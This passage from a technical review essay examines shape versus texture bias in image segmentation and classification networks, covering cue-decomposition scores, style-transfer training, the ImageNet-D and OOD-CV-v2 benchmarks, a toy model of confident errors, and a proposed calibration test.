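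Segmentation accuracy is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU). For the class "road", this is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels mark as road, divided by the number that either marks as road. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. With S for a network's mIoU on the smoothed images and T for its mIoU on the shuffled ones, the cue-decomposition score is:

score = (S / s) / (S / s + T / t)

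Here s and t are the averages of S and T over all the networks in the comparison. For classifiers, accuracy replaces mIoU.

Heinert and colleagues interpret a score above 0.5 as a bias towards shape. But because the score divides by the averages, a network with average results on both copies scores 0.5, whatever those averages are. The score therefore shows only whether a network favours shape more than the others do. The table gives examples for Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken mostly in German cities, with mIoU in percent.

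| Network | Original images | Smoothed | Shuffled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet (CNN) | 77.9 | 15.4 | 36.6 | 0.37 |
| DeepLabV3+ (CNN) | 80.2 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 0.42 |
| Mask2Former with a CNN | 80.8 | 21.1 | 32.1 | 0.48 |
| Mask2Former with a transformer | 83.5 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 0.57 |
| SETR (transformer) | 76.2 | 39.1 | 29.1 | 0.65 |

The fourth network does slightly better on shuffled images than on smoothed ones, yet its score of 0.57 counts as a shape bias. Transformers still do about twice as well as CNNs when texture is missing.

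The shuffled copies also keep some shape. Cityscapes images measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so even with 128 cells, the average cell is about 128 pixels across, large enough to hold a whole traffic sign or a distant pedestrian. Both copies also keep colour.

The two cues never conflict, so the score can't show which one a network would follow if they did. Still, across 43 ImageNet classifiers, the score's ranking had a correlation of 0.905 with the ranking from the cue-conflict test. Accuracy on the smoothed images alone had a slightly higher correlation, 0.925, so the shuffled images contribute nothing to this agreement.

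In segmentation, results on smoothed images also predict how robust a network is to noise, blur and changes in contrast. The rank correlation between mIoU on smoothed images and overall robustness was 0.76 on Cityscapes and 0.85 on ADE20k, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. For shuffled images, it was between 0.20 and 0.53 on Cityscapes, depending on the number of cells. Heinert and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mostly on how much a network can extract from shape. However, the transformers did better on both smoothed and corrupted images, so some other advantage of transformers could produce the same correlation. Smoothing also resembles blur, one of the corruptions tested. On Cityscapes, the correlation was 0.90 for blur but −0.13 for a filter that keeps only fine detail.

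### Several painting styles in one image

Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, used this score to test training on restyled street scenes. They used AdaIN and the same collection of paintings as Geirhos and colleagues, but divided each photograph into Voronoi cells and restyled each cell with its own painting. The cells don't follow the outlines of objects, so one car may be half Impressionist and half Cubist, and an abrupt change of texture no longer signals the edge of an object. The labels stay valid because restyling doesn't move the objects.

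The experiments used two networks, DeepLabV3+ (a CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone) and SegFormer-B1 (a small transformer). Each was trained from scratch on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, three times for each setting. For restyling, each image was divided into cells, from 1 (the whole image in one style) to 32. In some versions, only a random quarter, half or three quarters of the cells were restyled.

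| Training images | Original images | Smoothed | Shuffled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, originals | 74.4 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 0.48 |
| CNN, one style | 59.9 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 0.77 |
| CNN, 16 cells | 63.4 | 41.4 | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| CNN, 16 cells, half restyled | 71.1 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 0.66 |
| SegFormer, originals | 67.8 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 0.65 |
| SegFormer, one style | 59.2 | 43.5 | 14.5 | 0.81 |
| SegFormer, four cells | 58.1 | 43.3 | 14.2 | 0.81 |

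With 16 cells, the CNN's mIoU on smoothed images doubles, while its mIoU on shuffled images falls by almost half. The CNN has therefore become better at using shape as well as worse at using texture. The training images and the smoothed test images were made by unrelated procedures, so the gain isn't simply due to training on similar images.

Restyling every cell lowers mIoU on ordinary photographs by 11 points. Restyling only half of them reduces the loss to about three points and keeps more than half of the rise in the score. In an earlier study, adding whole photographs to Stylized-ImageNet removed most of the shape bias. Mixing original and restyled surfaces within one image may work better, although the two studies used different tasks and scores.

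Hamscher and colleagues measured robustness as the average mIoU on corrupted images divided by the mIoU on clean ones. This ratio rose from 27.1% to 53.9% for the CNN with 16 cells, and from 32.5% to 57.8% for SegFormer with four cells. Part of the increase comes from lower mIoU on clean images, but the CNN's average mIoU on corrupted images also rose, from about 20% to about 34%.

The CNN trained with one style per image had a shape-bias score of 0.77, close to the 0.79 with 16 cells, but was hardly more robust than the CNN trained on original photographs. A strong shape bias was therefore not enough for robustness, and the variety of styles within each image seems to have mattered more. Mummadi and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion with classifiers.

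Hamscher and colleagues repeated the experiment with the CNN on PASCAL Context, a collection of everyday photographs with 33 classes. Restyling raised the score there too, but mIoU on ordinary images fell more than it had for street scenes, from 52.3% to 39.9% with one style and to 36.1% with 16 cells. Texture appears to be more informative in these photographs than in street scenes, since a network trained only on shuffled images did relatively well on the originals.

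### Roads and pedestrians

Some things are easier to recognize by texture, which an average over all classes does not show. Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, trained separate networks on each cue and tested them on unaltered images. One network learned from smoothed scenes. The other learned from artificial scenes, made by cutting patches of each class out of the photographs, stitching them into mosaics and filling random Voronoi cells with the mosaics. Both networks saw colour, so the comparison is between shape with colour and texture with colour.

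On Cityscapes, the shape network reached an mIoU of 42.2% and the texture network 20.1%, compared with 65.2% for a network trained on the original images. On images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the scores were 61.5%, 56.5% and 75.7%.

In CARLA, the texture network did better on roads and the shape network on pedestrians. Mütze and colleagues computed the share of pixels that each network labelled correctly in each connected region of a class. The texture network found most of the road, even when it filled much of the image, while the shape network found only a small part of such large regions. This is likely because the middle of a smoothed road is a plain grey patch, and the nearest edge may be hundreds of pixels away. A pedestrian covers few pixels, almost all of them close to an outline, and clothes vary so much that their texture is little help in identifying the class.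 Mütze and colleagues found that the shape network was generally better at small objects and near borders.

The share of correctly labelled pixels shows the same division of labour in CARLA:

| Pixels | Shape network | Texture network |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a region | 82.6% | 89.8% |
| Near a border | 70.4% | 47.9% |

A network trained to rely entirely on shape might outline pedestrians better but miss large parts of the road. Using both shape and texture works better than using either alone. When Mütze and colleagues trained a small third network to weight the other two networks' predictions at every pixel, the mIoU on CARLA rose to 78.1%.

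Recognizing roads doesn't always depend on texture, however. On Cityscapes, the shape network was better inside regions too, with 88.6% against 75.1%. Mütze and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's small stock of textures, which makes a class easier to identify by its surface than it is in real images.

Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion*, provide another reason for caution. They compared a CNN trained and tested on original Cityscapes images with one trained and tested on copies strongly smoothed to remove texture. With smoothing, IoU fell only from 97.4% to 90.1% for roads and from 91.5% to 80.7% for vegetation, but from 62.6% to 24.0% for traffic lights. Traffic lights probably lost more because smoothing washed out their borders, rather than because they need texture far more than roads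 do, since losses were larger wherever the borders had become faint.

Restyling affected some classes much more than others. In the CNN trained with 16 cells, the IoU fell by about one point for roads and three for vegetation, but by 18 for traffic lights and 26 for motorcycles. Hamscher and colleagues found that rare classes generally lost the most, and suggest that motorcycles became harder to tell from bicycles. On PASCAL Context, restyling each image in one style lowered the IoU for sheep from 54.3% to 32.6%, but for bicycles only from 55.2% to 53.3%. This fits the idea that a network identifies sheep by their wool and bicycles by their frames. But aeroplanes lost about as much as sheep, and Hamscher and colleagues found no general rule for which kinds of object are affected.

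### Simulated and generated training images

Street scenes are expensive to label by hand, which makes synthetic training images attractive. Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues found that smoothing images from the CARLA simulator to reduce texture made a CNN trained on them worse at segmenting real streets, even though ignoring texture should help if the synthetic textures are unrealistic. A CNN trained on original CARLA images reached an mIoU of 19.5% on Cityscapes, and one trained on smoothed CARLA images only 10.6%. In the other direction, from Cityscapes to CARLA, mild smoothing of the training images lowered the mIoU from 48.9% to 32.5%. The researchers point out that objects in CARLA have unusually angular shapes. A network trained on CARLA therefore gains little by relying on shape instead of texture.

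No shape-bias score appears to have been published for a driving network trained only on images from a diffusion model or a world model (a generator that predicts how a scene will continue). The closest measurement is in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), which applies the cue-decomposition score to automotive near-infrared images. On the car-interior images, networks of every architecture tested relied more on texture when trained only on synthetic data than when trained on real data. Restyling the synthetic images usually raised the score. Altering them with a generator also tended to make networks rely more on shape, but the size and even the direction of the change depended on the architecture and the kind of alteration.

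This differs from the results of Singh and colleagues, whose classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images mostly had a stronger shape bias than comparable ones trained on photographs. Both findings could be right. If synthetic scenes repeat a few textures, as CARLA's do, texture is a very reliable cue and training favors using it. Text-to-image prompts for sculptures and sketches make texture less reliable. A street-scene generator whose asphalt always looks the same might therefore increase texture bias, even if it draws cars and pedestrians well.

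## Confident errors on real objects with unusual textures

A car in a printed vinyl wrap, a chair in a knitted cover and a dog in a costume all keep roughly their usual shape but lose their usual surface texture. When a classifier mislabels such objects, its confidence matters as well as the number of errors. An error made with low confidence does less harm because a person or another system can then check the answer.

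### A model with two cues

A toy model shows when an unusual surface leads to a confident mistake. Its weights are invented for illustration and don't describe any real network. There are two classes and two cues. The shape cue s is +1 if the shape points to the correct class and −1 if it points to the other one, and the texture cue t works the same way:

p(correct) = sigmoid(ws × s + wt × t), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

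The weights ws and wt set how much each cue counts. If p(correct) is below 0.5, the model chooses the wrong class, with a confidence of 1 − p(correct).

| Model | ws | wt | Cues agree | Texture misleads | Shape misleads | Texture fits neither class (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture-led | 1 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Shape-led | 4 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Equal weights | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

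When texture points to the wrong class, the texture-led model's sum is 1 − 4 = −3 and p(correct) is 0.05, so it gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence. The shape-led model gives the right answer with 95% confidence, and the model with equal weights gives each answer a probability of 50%.

When the cues agree, the sum is 5 for all three models, so we can't distinguish them using ordinary photographs. ECE doesn't help much either. Suppose that texture misleads in one photograph out of 100, the cues agree in the rest, and each model's predictions all fall into one bin. The texture-led model is right 99% of the time with an average confidence of 99.3%, so its ECE is 0.003. The shape-led model gets every photograph right with the same average confidence, but its ECE is slightly worse, at 0.007.

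Relying on shape can also cause confident errors. The shape-led model classifies a cake baked in the shape of a shoe as a shoe with 95% confidence, even though it has the texture of cake.

The last column describes a surface that belongs to neither class, such as a plain but unusual colour. Even the texture-led model then classifies the object correctly, though with less confidence. The risk comes from surfaces that resemble another class, such as zebra stripes on a car.

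In this model, when texture misleads, the sign of ws − wt determines the answer and the size of the difference determines the confidence. Halving both weights of the texture-led model leaves its preference for texture unchanged but lowers its confidence in the wrong answer from 95% to 82%. Shape bias would not show this change because it is calculated only from the model's answers.

### ImageNet-D

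In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to make test images of objects with unusual textures, materials and backgrounds. They combined 113 object classes with 47 textures, 32 materials and 468 backgrounds, in prompts such as "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather".

Most of the resulting images were easy to classify. A large CLIP model correctly classified about 94% of those with changed textures or materials, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. To make the test harder, the researchers kept only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. People then removed images that didn't clearly show the intended object. Of the 4,835 that remained, 498 have unusual textures, 573 have unusual materials and 3,764 have unusual backgrounds.

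| Model | ImageNet photographs | Unusual textures | Unusual materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 22.9% | 29.3% |
| LLaVa | 79.3% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

None of these five models was used in the selection. LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models, and they only had to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that the large CLIP model ranked highest. LLaVa scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

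These large drops don't measure how often an unusual surface causes a mistake, because the selection removed nearly all the images that models got right. As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the selected photographs, CLIP scored 11.1%, LLaVa 41.4% and MiniGPT-4 65.2%, all lower than their scores on ImageNet-D as a whole (21.9%, 49.7% and 72.0%). Choosing images that other models fail on is therefore enough to produce drops this large, even without unusual surfaces.

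Training with Stylized-ImageNet lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-D from 10.2% to 8.8%. However, these scores cover the whole test set, and more than three quarters of the images have a changed background rather than a changed surface.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet together with the easier generated images from their pool, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. Further training on ImageNet alone reached only 10.4%. Some of this gain must come from the generator and prompts that the added training images share with ImageNet-D. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in varied settings, the advantage over further ImageNet training was much smaller, at 26.1% against 24.8%.

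The ImageNet-D study used only generated objects and measured accuracy, not confidence, so its results can't show how confidently a classifier would misclassify a real backpack made of an unusual material.

### Photographs of real objects

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real photographs for *OOD-CV-v2* using web searches such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". They sorted the photographs by what was unusual about them and discarded any that were unusual in more than one way. The texture group contains 1,382 objects from ten classes, including cars, buses, chairs and sofas. Unlike ImageNet-D, it wasn't limited to images that models had already failed on.

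A ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on ordinary photographs of the ten classes, recognized 83.9% of ordinary objects and 67.6% of those with unusual textures. Some of the drop may come from differences in the mix of classes between the two groups. Chairs and dining tables make up 43% of the texture group and 14% of the ordinary test images, and they may be harder to recognize than trains, which are common among the ordinary images.

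| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary objects | Unusual texture | Unusual shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83.9% | 67.6% | 68.7% |
| With style transfer | 81.2% | 68.3% | 65.6% |

Style transfer raised the score on unusual textures by 0.7 points and lowered the scores on ordinary objects and unusual shapes by about three points each. This is the same trade-off as in the toy model, though the gain is tiny. Zhao and colleagues saw a larger benefit in object detection, where style transfer raised the score on unusual textures from 34.6% to 38.0% and slightly improved the score on ordinary objects.

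Objects with both an unusual texture and an unusual shape were much harder, and the ResNet-50 trained on photographs recognized only 45.7% of them. If the separate drops for texture and shape simply added together, it would have recognized about 52%. When only one of the two is unusual, the other often seems to make up for it.

The cue-conflict test may exaggerate how strongly texture misleads a network on real objects, because the test's textures also cover the background, while a vinyl wrap covers only the car. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that confining the texture to the object raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 66.3%. Shrinking the object to half its size as well raised it to 87.7%, although fewer of the answers then matched either cue. So a network that strongly prefers texture on the standard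 test may still recognize many wrapped cars by their shape.

### Confidence when texture changes

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy but not confidence. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) studied confidence in *Err on the Side of Texture*. They first gave an ImageNet ResNet-50 about 363,000 generated pictures of pure textures, such as grids and stripes, with no object in them. The model assigned more than 25,000 of these pictures (about 7%) to an object class with over 96% confidence, which shows that texture alone can sometimes produce near certainty.

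Hoak and colleagues determined which of 56 textures each photograph in a set of ordinary ImageNet images contained. Across eight networks, confidence was up to 40 points higher when a photograph had the most common texture of the predicted class than when it had another texture. In ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, more than 90% of the images had a texture other than the usual one for their true class. They conclude that misleading textures explain the confident mistakes on these images.

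This conclusion is too strong, because they inferred each photograph's texture from the classifier's own output. Their method compares the probabilities for a photograph with the network's typical predictions for each texture and picks the closest match:

texture of image = the texture whose typical predictions have the highest cosine similarity to the image's class probabilities

If the network confidently predicts "honeycomb", the method will tend to pick whichever texture usually leads to "honeycomb", whatever the surface looks like. A less confident prediction spreads its probability over several classes and may match another texture better. Some of the link between texture and confidence therefore comes from the method itself. The 90% figure is also less striking than it sounds, since random assignment among 56 equally common textures would mismatch about 98% of the time.

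The inferred textures did, however, often match human judgment. Ten graduate students, choosing among four options, picked the same texture as the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A fairer test would have people label the textures in ImageNet-A without seeing the network's predictions.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this circularity with a controlled experiment in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They drew handwritten digits with textured strokes and varied how often the texture matched the digit during training. They fitted simple classifiers to ten fixed image representations, including several from pretrained networks, and tested them on digits with another digit's texture.

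They don't list ECE separately, but they include it in a combined score, so subtraction recovers it:

ECE = combined score − (1 − accuracy) − share of texture answers

| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy on conflicting digits | Texture answers | ECE on conflicting digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58.9% | 5.1% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 17.4% | 0.27 |
| 75% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 0.38 |
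| 100%, degraded images | 3.8% | 79.6% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 0.96 |

In the last row, nearly every answer is wrong and the average confidence is about 96%, much as with the texture-led toy model. When texture is uninformative about the digit during training, accuracy is far higher and ECE far lower. But 41% of the answers are still wrong, and ECE combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how confident the model is when it is wrong.

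Degrading the training images hardly helped, because texture still predicted the digit perfectly. The same could happen with a generator that draws fur badly but consistently.

The benefit of unpredictable textures can also disappear quickly. In another experiment, Park and colleagues laid artificial textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object. Networks trained on textures that predicted the object no better than chance got 30.5% of images right when shape and texture conflicted. After one pass of fine-tuning on images with highly predictive textures, they got 4.7% right. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs might also undo the effect of generated images with varied surfaces, though texture predicts the object less reliably in photographs.

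On ordinary photographs, training methods that raise shape bias don't all change calibration in the same direction. *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found a statistically significant link between shape bias and calibration error across 326 networks, but these networks also differ in many other ways. The paper also compared smaller groups of networks that differ mainly in how they were trained. Its calibration error combines ECE with a related measure, so the values are much smaller than the ECEs above.

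| Change from standard supervised networks | Shape bias | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Vision-language training | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
| Self-supervised training, then a new final layer | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |

Shape bias rises in every row, but calibration gets worse in two and better in one. The change for adversarial training is small enough that it could be due to chance. The groups also differ in many ways besides shape bias, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of shape bias.

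No one appears to have published a measurement of how confidently classifiers trained on generated images misclassify real objects with changed surfaces. The closest evidence is from Singh and colleagues, who found that such classifiers were poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, where images are unusual in many ways besides texture.

### Three separate claims

The hope that generated images will prevent confident errors depends on three claims: training on them increases shape bias, a stronger shape bias reduces errors on objects with unusual textures, and it lowers confidence in the errors that remain. Any of these could be true without the others.

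The evidence that generated data can raise shape bias is good, especially for images designed to break the link between an object's surface and its class. For ordinary Stable Diffusion images, the effect depends heavily on the prompts and was small in the most closely matched comparison.

There is much less evidence that a stronger shape bias reduces errors on real objects with odd surfaces. Hermann and colleagues found that networks with a stronger shape bias did better on sketches and stylized photographs, but neither kind of image shows a real object with an odd surface. On the photographs in OOD-CV-v2, style transfer helped classification very little, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much it changed the network's shape bias. Training on generated images helped much more on ImageNet-D, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, so greater variety in the training data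 could explain the gain. Benarous and colleagues also found it hard to separate the effects of shape bias, diversity and realism on how well networks trained on synthetic images perform on realistic ones.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a stronger shape bias makes classifiers trained on generated images less confident in the errors they still make. Among Singh and colleagues' classifiers, the prompts that gave a higher shape bias did not give a lower expected calibration error (ECE). In the toy model, a higher shape bias can lower confidence in errors or leave it unchanged. Changing the shape and texture weights from 1 and 4 to 2 and 3 lowers confidence in a texture-driven mistake from 95% to 73%. With weights of 4 and 1, the model no longer makes that mistake but makes an equally confident one when shape is misleading.

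### A test of confidence on wrong answers

A fair test would start with three training sets: real photographs, Stable Diffusion images made from class names, and Stable Diffusion images made from prompts that vary the object's surface. The sets would have the same classes and number of images, and the same network would be trained on each set several times with the same settings. The real photographs should come from the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, so that a difference in source isn't mistaken for an effect of generation.

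The networks would probably still differ in accuracy and general confidence. Temperature scaling can correct some of this by dividing all of a network's class scores by one number, chosen on ordinary photographs to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. This changes the network's confidence in its answers but not the answers. Comparing networks with similar accuracy, for example by varying the training set size, would remove another source of confusion.

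The test images should be photographs of real objects, ideally in pairs that differ only in the surface, such as the same car before and after wrapping. Researchers should choose them without looking at any model's answers, because picking images that models get wrong would repeat the problem with ImageNet-D. People should record whether each new surface resembles another class, because the toy model predicts confident mistakes mainly when it does. The test should also include some objects with misleading shapes, such as the shoe-shaped cake, to check whether networks that make fewer confident mistakes on unusual textures make more on misleading shapes.

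Comparing the average confidence of each network's mistakes could make the better network look worse. Suppose one network makes three mistakes, with confidences of 55%, 60% and 95%. A better network corrects the first two and makes the third with 90% confidence. Its average confidence on mistakes is therefore 90%, compared with 70% for the first network, although it did better on every image. Two other figures avoid this problem: the share of all test objects that a network gets wrong with more than, say, 90% confidence, and the difference in confidence on the objects that both networks get wrong. The second figure directly measures whether a network is less confident in the errors that remain. It should also be compared with the same difference on ordinary objects, in case one network is less confident about everything.

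If one network made confident mistakes on 10% of the objects and another on 5%, testing about 430 objects per network would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The texture group in OOD-CV-v2 is three times that size. A first version of the test could run existing synthetic clones and photograph-trained networks on this group and record their confidence, although the two kinds of network would not have had matched training.
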